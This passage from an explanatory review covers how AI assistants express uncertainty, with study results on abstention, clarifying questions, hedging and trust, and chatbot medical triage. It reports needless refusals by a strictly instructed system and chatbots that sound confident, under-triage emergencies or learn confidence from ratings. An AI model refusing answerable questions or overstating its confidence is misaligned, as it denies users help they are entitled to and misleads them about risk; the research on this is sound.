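Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely the case for drug doses but may not be for quiz questions.

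These results don't show how many of the declined questions a model would have got right, but an experiment Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026 gives a better idea. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. The rates of wrong answers below come from subtracting published scores, so rounding could shift them by a point.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
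|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The models avoided about two to four wrong answers for every right one they lost. This is worthwhile unless wrong answers are almost harmless. Most of the remaining errors are ones the models made consistently, which this method can't catch.

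Strict instructions can make an assistant decline too often. *MARO* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. A system with a strict instruction to refuse declined all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of these needless refusals, the system had retrieved at least one passage with supporting evidence.

Other models decline too rarely. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and counted how often models still picked an answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked one least often, but still did so on 17% of questions in one test and 54% in a medical one. Qwen models picked one at least 90% of the time on every test.

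### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A developer can try to control an assistant's caution by telling it to answer only when it is, say, 90% sure. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment declined more often when told to use a higher threshold. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, before the consistency check, every one of them would have scored better by never answering.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models hardly respond to the threshold they are given. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are much weaker than the leading systems. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%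 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models seem to have responded to the suggested phrase and ignored the level of risk.

A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, showing an answer only if its recalibrated confidence estimate is above the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't lead to more answers. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but only with estimates recalibrated on the same kinds of questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the method did worse than the instruction at 75%, because of the weakness of recalibration described earlier.

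### Asking about what only the user knows

Sometimes the assistant has the facts it needs about the world but not about the user. The courier in the earlier example had a 30% chance of needing more than two weeks off work, and paying £60 for standby was worthwhile if the chance was above 15%. Suppose half of all couriers carry heavy parcels and have a 50% chance of a long recovery, while the other half carry documents and have a 10% chance. Without asking what a courier carries, the assistant has to give everyone the same 30%, so they all pay for standby.

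If the assistant asks what the courier carries, users whose courier carries documents can avoid paying the £60 and accept an average loss of £40 (10% of £400). The question saves them £20 each and changes nothing for the others, so it is worth £10 on average, a lot for a few seconds' typing. By the same reasoning, a question that couldn't change the user's decision wastes their time.

Clarifying questions also affect how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements for each decision. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation. The researchers had prepared the recommendations with AI models. One of the three recommendations met every requirement,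 and the other two each broke one.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding whether to change it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

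All these differences were statistically significant. The questions increased acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations by similar amounts, so people became more willing to accept a recommendation but no better at telling whether it was sound. Trust ratings did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would again have missed a change in reliance.

People were especially likely to miss faults in the parts they had been asked about. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part covered by a question, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with that part, or looked less closely at a suggestion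 that matched their preference.

This experiment measured the side effect of questions more than their benefit, because recommendations had the same number of faults whether or not the assistant asked anything. In ordinary use, a good question can prevent a fault. The questions did have one clear benefit: people asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11% of recommendations instead of 19%. Still, an assistant that has asked a patient about asthma should probably check its answer about asthma more carefully, because the patient may not check it carefully. Zheng and colleagues suggest automatic checks of this kind.

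### What each option costs the user

| Option | Time | Effort | Need that may go unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | No consistent change | Choosing between the answers | The right answer is missing from about one list in ten, if the developer aims for 90% |
| Clarifying question | Time to answer it, against about 46 seconds less spent on the recommendation | Low, at 2.8 out of 7 for agreement that answering took extra effort | Usually none, but the user is more likely to accept a faulty answer |
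| "I don't know" | However long it takes to find the answer elsewhere | Finding a source and understanding it | The whole question, if the user has nowhere else to look |

The time and effort figures come from separate experiments on different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. When Zheng and colleagues measured how long people spent on each recommendation, they left out the time spent answering questions, so the 46 seconds is not a net saving.

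No experiment here measured what people do after a refusal, but the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some idea. The AI got half of the questions in that experiment wrong. People without an AI took about half a minute longer than those who saw its unhedged answers but were right more often, so a refusal would have led to better decisions. A refusal is a much bigger setback for somebody who needs a solicitor they can't afford, or who gives up.

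How much a user loses from a refusal also depends on how much the assistant withholds. If it is unsure of the starting dose of labetalol, it can still explain what the drug treats, ask whether the patient has asthma, and say that the dose is in the leaflet. The patient then only has to look up the dose.

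## Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A company might hesitate to let its assistant express doubt for fear of losing users to a more confident rival. People often assume that whoever sounds more confident knows more, a tendency psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". If people distrust any adviser who admits doubt, an assistant that is honest about its uncertainty will lose their trust. The opposing view is that people react badly only to doubt that is vague or badly explained. In that case, an assistant could be honest and lose little trust if it chose its words well.

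### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons tried to separate the two views in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), a set of 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of them, participants predicted the results of sports matches with help from several advisers. The researchers based the advice on betting markets, so it was always good, but they varied its wording. The table shows how people rated each wording compared with a flat prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win".

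| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am 57% confident that…" | About the same |
| A range for the total points | No worse |
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Better |

So people rated advisers lower for saying they were unsure, but not for giving a numerical probability for the match. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes "probably" as the one exception among the uncertain forecasts. More than 80% of people choosing between two advisers preferred the one who gave an approximate percentage to the one who made a definite prediction, according to figures quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022). The medical experiment described earlier fits this pattern, since "I'm not sure, but" made people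 less willing to use the AI and "It's not clear, but" did not.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but only when the situation itself is uncertain. People know that a baseball game is uncertain, so they can tell that an adviser who says flatly that the Cubs will win is overstating the case. But the starting dose of labetalol is printed in a leaflet, so a patient may reasonably expect an adviser to know it, and think less of one who offers a percentage.

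### Ranges and vague statements in the news

Official statistics are a closer match for questions of that kind, because they concern facts that somebody could in principle know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table combines the four experiments and shows, in standard deviations, how much these groups' responses differed from those of participants who saw the figure alone.

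| | Range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Lower trust in the figure is not necessarily bad, because people should rely on a figure less once they know it is uncertain. Lower trust in the source is more worrying, since it could lead people to ignore the next figure too. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, and the vague sentence reduced it slightly. If one person who saw the figure alone and one who saw the vague sentence were picked at random, the first would trust the source more about 56% of the time.

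These results support the view that vague expressions of doubt reduce trust more, but ranges may instead reduce trust less because they convey less doubt. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not see the figure as significantly more or less uncertain. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. Users may therefore keep trusting an assistant that writes "an estimated 100 mg" only because they don't notice that the figure is uncertain.

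A field experiment on the BBC News website in October 2019 suggests that admitting doubt need not reduce trust. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", while others read only "3.9%". Those given the range saw the figure as slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much. The range was narrow, though, so readers had little reason to be alarmed.

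Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with a much wider numerical range. In spring 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, neither wording affected trust in the source, whether the figure described last week's deaths or predicted next week's. But the range did not make the figure seem more uncertain either, so trust in the source may have held only because readers did not take the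 range as a sign of doubt.

Reviews of the wider literature also find small effects. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect on trust in the source, and found no overall effect. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so participants had no earlier opinion of them to revise.

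An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but less competent. People's reactions may also depend on what they already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to place less trust in a statement that admitted uncertainty if the evidence supported their existing view. A patient who already thinks a dose is safe might similarly be irritated by an assistant that agrees but hedges. In the 2020 experiments, however, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty in migration figures.

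The reason for the doubt may matter more. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting a lack of consensus lowered it by 0.12. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe research in which a source was less credible when half the experts contradicted the other half than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. If experts do disagree, an assistant has to say so, but it should not use "experts disagree" as a polite way of saying that it doesn't know.

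Admitting doubt can also put people off the thing they are asking about, even if they still trust the source. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), uncertainty about a new treatment made people think it less effective and less acceptable. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, found that framing information around uncertainty raised doubt and lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. Such caution may be right when the evidence is weak, but when the evidence is strong, dwelling on uncertainty misleads people as much as hiding it does.

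### What confident mistakes do to later trust

Most of these studies measured trust before anyone could find out whether the statement was right. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust over 60 questions in about seven minutes. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then saw whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

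One group saw 60 answers with informative confidence scores. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more like the first ten. A third group saw the same sequence as the second, but with five right answers at 10% to 40% confidence in place of the five wrong ones.

The confident errors lowered people's bets by about 1.4 cents. The needlessly doubtful answers lowered bets much less but reduced earnings almost as much. After the five misleading answers, people gained an average of 4.0 cents per question if the AI had been confident and wrong, and 4.2 cents if it had been doubtful and right, compared with 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither. An assistant therefore can't prevent these lower earnings by hedging on everything.

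The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows some of the results for the ordinary questions that followed.

| Confident errors in a row | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
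| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five, people eventually relearned how to read the confidence scores and judged the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen no confident errors, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. This caution reduced their earnings, because someone who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent they bet and would earn most by betting the full 10 cents.

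Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI made confident errors in only one subject, either trivia or mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other. A chatbot's confident error about a film could therefore make someone less willing to accept its correct answer about a drug.

The experiment probably exaggerates the damage in one respect. On the ordinary questions, the AI was always right when its confidence was above 55%, so the five errors were the first exceptions, and they came one after another. Users of a real assistant, which is sometimes wrong at 90% confidence from the start, might be less shocked by one more mistake. The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain, because each of the main groups had only about 30 people.

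### Why one session can mislead

A hedge can lower trust as soon as the user reads it, but it protects trust only if the user later discovers that the answer was wrong. Suppose that a hedge immediately lowers trust by 0.1 points, and that discovering an error lowers trust by 0.5 points less if the answer was hedged than if it was confident. If 40% of the hedged answers are wrong and users discover every error, the average benefit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points, which is twice the initial loss. If users discover only one error in five, the average benefit falls to 0.04 points and the hedges lower trust overall. An experiment that ends before participants learn the answers will always show zero benefit.

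Research on changing scientific evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty early helps preserve trust when the evidence later changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding later changed, the authority kept more trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. In a similar British experiment with 328 people, trust in the government fell further after conflicting news about a vaccine if the original announcement had sounded certain. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations, larger than the loss of trust from a vague sentence in the news experiments.

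One likely reason is that an error surprises users less after a warning. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work arguing that changes in trust depend on what users expected, not only on whether the AI was right. This would also explain why a hedge has to come at the right time. "I'm not sure" prepares the user for an error in that answer, but not for a confident error in the next one.

People may also accept stated uncertainty after seeing how earlier forecasts compared with the results. In their later research, Gaertig and Simmons suspected that ranges would become less persuasive once people had seen some results fall outside them. In three of their experiments, they showed some participants an adviser's earlier forecasts next to the actual results. Ranges had much the same effect on whether people followed the advice, with or without this record.

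Single-session studies can also overstate how well hedges work, because participants have no time to tire of them. Studies of longer use are still rare. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The share using AI for difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in checking the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper presents this as a drift towards overreliance. But people may also have become more realistic about how hard it is to check an AI's work, and a change over time can't show whether the way the AI expressed its confidence contributed.

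Trust and reliance can also diverge over time. *Missing Pieces* (2024) is a longitudinal study of gig drivers who use an AI decision aid and whose earnings in each time slot depend on supply and demand. It points out that a driver might trust the tool in general but not want to rely on it when conditions are especially uncertain. A monthly trust questionnaire could miss this, as well as a loss of skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that existing research on repeated use examines whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they stay able to reason without it.

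### The same warning on every answer

Many chatbots display a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Because it is the same for every response, it can't help users decide which answers to check.

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. If every answer carries the same disclaimer and the user picks 20 at random, they will find two errors on average. If the assistant instead hedges on only 20 answers, six of them wrong, the user can check those and find six errors. To do this, the assistant only needs to be moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

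A standing disclaimer could still help people who believe a chatbot is never wrong, by lowering their general trust in it. But like the stern warning in the earlier example, it could do more harm than good when the assistant is usually right.

A disclaimer may be more useful if it tells people what to do. In a 2021 experiment with voice assistants, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting on medical advice. Checking first is sensible when the possible harm is large, even if most of the advice is right. However, participants reported only their intentions, and they had not heard the same message hundreds of times before.

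TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* notes that users may give more authority to a chatbot that appears to speak for a hospital, a bank or a public agency. The institution's name at the top of the page can then outweigh a warning in small print. Some people in the medical experiment already suspected that an AI hedged for legal reasons, and a warning that never changes gives them more reason to think so.

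### Whether user ratings reward confidence

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so if people prefer confident answers, a chatbot can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. The reward model and the trivia games described earlier both suggest that people have this preference.

Other evidence suggests that the preference is narrower. People in the sports studies preferred percentages to flat predictions, and in the word-guessing game they were most satisfied with an AI that expressed medium uncertainty. The pressure may therefore apply mainly to phrases like "I'm not sure". If so, a developer could avoid some of it by having the assistant say how likely its answer is to be right. It is less clear that raters would prefer a percentage when the question has a definite answer, such as a dose.

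The preference also depends on what raters know. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they could not easily find out how accurate the advisers were. A rater who judges an answer about labetalol without looking up the dose is in that position, as is a user who clicks a thumbs-up button before taking the first tablet. Both can reward a confident answer before anyone discovers that it is wrong.

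The earlier arithmetic about trust also applies to ratings. Suppose a hedge lowers an answer's rating by 0.1 points, and a hedged error scores 0.5 points higher than a confident one if the rater notices the error. When 40% of the hedged answers are wrong but raters notice only one error in five, training will discourage hedging. If the developer shows raters the correct answers, so that they notice every error, hedges will raise the average rating whenever more than 20% of the answers are wrong. Hedges will still lower the average when only 5% are wrong, so the chatbot would learn to hedge on doubtful answers and state the others plainly.

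## Health advice

Someone who asks an assistant about a symptom usually has to choose between treating it at home, seeing a doctor and going to an emergency department. Medical staff call this sorting triage. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the triage advice that chatbots give patients, cites a poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Under-triage, which is advice to seek less urgent care than the person needs, may delay treatment, while over-triage leads to an unnecessary visit.

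### Three options and a small probability

Suppose three people ask an AI assistant about stomach pain at ten in the evening. In this invented example, staying at home costs each of them nothing if the cause is minor, £500 if they needed to see a doctor that week, and £20,000 if it is an emergency. Seeing a doctor the next day costs £50, or £8,000 in an emergency because treatment starts late. Going to the emergency department costs £200 in time and lost sleep, whatever the cause.

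| Person | Minor | Needs a doctor this week | Emergency | Average loss: home | Average loss: doctor tomorrow | Average loss: emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% | £45 | £58 | £200 |
| B | 82% | 17% | 1% | £285 | £130 | £200 |
| C | 80% | 17% | 3% | £685 | £289 | £200 |

An assistant could truthfully tell all three that the cause is probably minor. Yet A should stay at home, B should see a doctor and C should go to the emergency department tonight. B and C have almost the same chance of a minor cause, but the chance of an emergency is 1% for B and 3% for C. As with the earlier example of the swollen calf, the assistant has to estimate how likely the dangerous causes are, as well as the most likely one. A developer would need hundreds of similar past cases to tell a true 1% from a true 3%.

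### Why "see a doctor" carries little information

An assistant can avoid this estimate by telling nearly everyone to see a doctor. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real questions from online medical platforms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended a professional in some form.

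The published counts make it possible to work out how much this advice reveals about urgency.

| What the answer recommended | Number of answers | Share that were replies to high-urgency questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 908 | 17.6% |
| A professional, in some form | 881 | At most 18.2% |
| A professional, without conditions | 773 | 20.2% |
| A professional only if symptoms last or get worse, or none at all | 135 | 3.0% |

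Someone who reads "you should see a doctor" learns almost nothing about how urgent their problem is. Milder answers were much more informative, since only 4 of the 135 were replies to high-urgency questions. But at least 177 of the models' 308 answers to low-urgency questions recommended a professional without conditions.

Urgent wording, such as "seek medical attention immediately", was also more informative. Only 7% of the answers that used it were replies to low-urgency questions, although such questions made up 34% of the total. GPT-4o used it in 23 answers, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency questions got no urgent wording, while Claude Sonnet 4 used it in 87, including at least 38 replies to questions of intermediate urgency. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed only moderately well with doctors who checked a sample. Reis and colleagues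 didn't assess whether the medical advice was right.

### The decline of disclaimers

Advice to see a doctor was nearly universal, but explicit medical disclaimers had almost disappeared by 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to 17 models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The average share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

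The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the yearly averages combine large differences between models and topics. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57% of its answers. Across all years, only 2.5% of answers about drug safety included one, so a patient asking about labetalol would hardly ever have seen one. The study also reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the 1.05% doesn't fit its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer with 69% of chest X-rays, and the four models from 2025 average about 10% across all the images.

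Sharma and colleagues found almost no disclaimers in 2025, while Reis and colleagues found referrals in 97% of answers. These results are compatible because Sharma and colleagues did not count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer. Chatbots had largely stopped describing their own limits but still told people whom to see. Apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini still display the standing notice described earlier, "AI can make mistakes".

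Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better than the standard notice. The 500 American participants all read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. One group saw only that notice. The other groups first read cards that each described a risk of AI advice and gave an example, and some of these groups also read why such errors happen. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. Explaining the errors had no clear additional effect.

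However, people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI (3.85, against 3.97 with the standard notice). The cards seem to have made them warier without helping them decide which questions to be wary about. People with more knowledge of AI did report more confidence after reading them. The lower trust may still be useful, because in the group without cards, the people who understood AI least trusted it most. But participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would improve decisions.

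### When the public used chatbots for triage

A much larger study did ask people to decide what to do. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

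Participants could talk as long as they liked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
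| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If 33% of people with a chatbot named a relevant condition, for example, about 46% of the control group would have. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

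In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, participants began by giving the model only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly sent to emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

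At least as much information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions. Unranked lists have this weakness, as described earlier. Participants might have chosen better if the models had indicated which condition was most likely and which was most dangerous, but the study did not compare ways of expressing uncertainty. Some participants relied on tone instead, and one explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

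The usual tests of medical AI did not reveal these problems. For some conditions, the models scored above 80% on exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. When a second AI model played the patient, it chose the right action 57% of the time, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

### The fact the user leaves out

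A confidence estimate describes the answer to the question as the user wrote it. CARE-Bench gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". They need emergency care if they also have weakness on one side of the body, but brief self-care advice may be enough if they skipped a meal and soon recovered.

Suppose 1,000 people send this message. Twenty of them have weakness on one side, and 12 of those 20 are having an emergency, as are 4 of the other 980. An assistant that tells everyone it is 98% sure there is no emergency is well calibrated, because 984 of the 1,000 are not having one. But for someone with one-sided weakness who hasn't mentioned it, the chance of an emergency is 60%. Comparing repeated answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because all of them would be based on the same incomplete message.

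More information would reduce this uncertainty, but only the user has it. The assistant can ask whether one side of the body feels weak. It can also make its answer conditional: "This is probably harmless, but call an ambulance if one side of your body is weak or you have trouble speaking." Doctors call this safety-netting. People can use it to correct for what they left out, and they learn much more from it than from "98% sure" or "see a doctor". In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), ChatGPT gave complete safety-netting advice in 73% of 60 answers, Gemini in 63% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 50%.

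Lay users seem willing to answer questions before getting health advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people brought their own health questions to two assistants, one of which asked for missing details before answering. They preferred the one that asked for its helpfulness, relevance and even efficiency. The study measured their impressions, not what they did about their health. In the experiment on apartments and smart locks described earlier, people checked a recommendation less carefully after answering questions, so the assistant's questions need to cover the dangerous possibilities.

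### How accurate newer models are

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three more recent models on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them about high-risk cases.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or acceptable level of care | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
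| Over-triage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage in high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

Even the best of the three recommended too little care in about one in twelve high-risk cases. A confident tone would be most dangerous in those answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found much worse results for the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They varied each of 60 written cases in 16 ways, which gave 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. For example, it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. When friends or relatives in a case played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases often changed,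 mostly towards less urgent care. A patient who repeats a relative's reassurance could therefore get a less cautious answer.

A reply to this study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the way researchers pose the cases affects the failure rate. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), but half of the cases needed emergency care, so a system that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The same rule would be right about 18% of the time on the questions that Reis and colleagues collected.

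All these tests give the model a complete written case, as Bean and colleagues did when they tested models alone. Newer models may also be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out, but these tests don't measure that.

### Whether lay people notice bad advice

Lay users would have less need for an AI to express uncertainty if they could recognise poor medical answers themselves. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether they can in three experiments with 300 people. They took 150 questions from an online medical service and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them. Four doctors rated the accuracy of 56% of the answers as high and 44% as low. In the second experiment, participants rated a mixture of these answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them.

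| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. If ratings are normally distributed, a random high-accuracy AI answer would get a higher trust rating than a random low-accuracy one only about 56% of the time. In another of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

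An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" because most of the doctors said "maybe" when asked if it was accurate, so the label did not always mean the answer was wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had other doctors rate answers from the AI and from doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label suggests. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients.

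A more recent experiment used claims that were definitely false. Researchers from the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University had 477 American adults go through a scripted chat with a health assistant called Aida. One version of Aida made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter. The other gave the same information without these features. The study appeared in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, and a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), describes its results.

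People found the chatty version less cold and mechanical, but no more accurate or objective. Those who found it less cold and mechanical trusted its answers more, including the false ones. A friendly style can therefore counteract a hedge in the same reply, as lengthy explanations did in the experiments described earlier.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the claims. A "check this information" button that didn't work had almost no effect on trust, but people who checked the information trusted it much less. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. All the claims that people could check were false, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking would make people trust correct advice more.

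The type of explanation a chatbot gives may affect trust mainly when the illness is unfamiliar. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, showed 750 people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less common disease. The type of explanation made no difference to trust for migraine, but may have made a small difference for temporal arteritis (*p* = 0.09).

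### An explanation from a nurse

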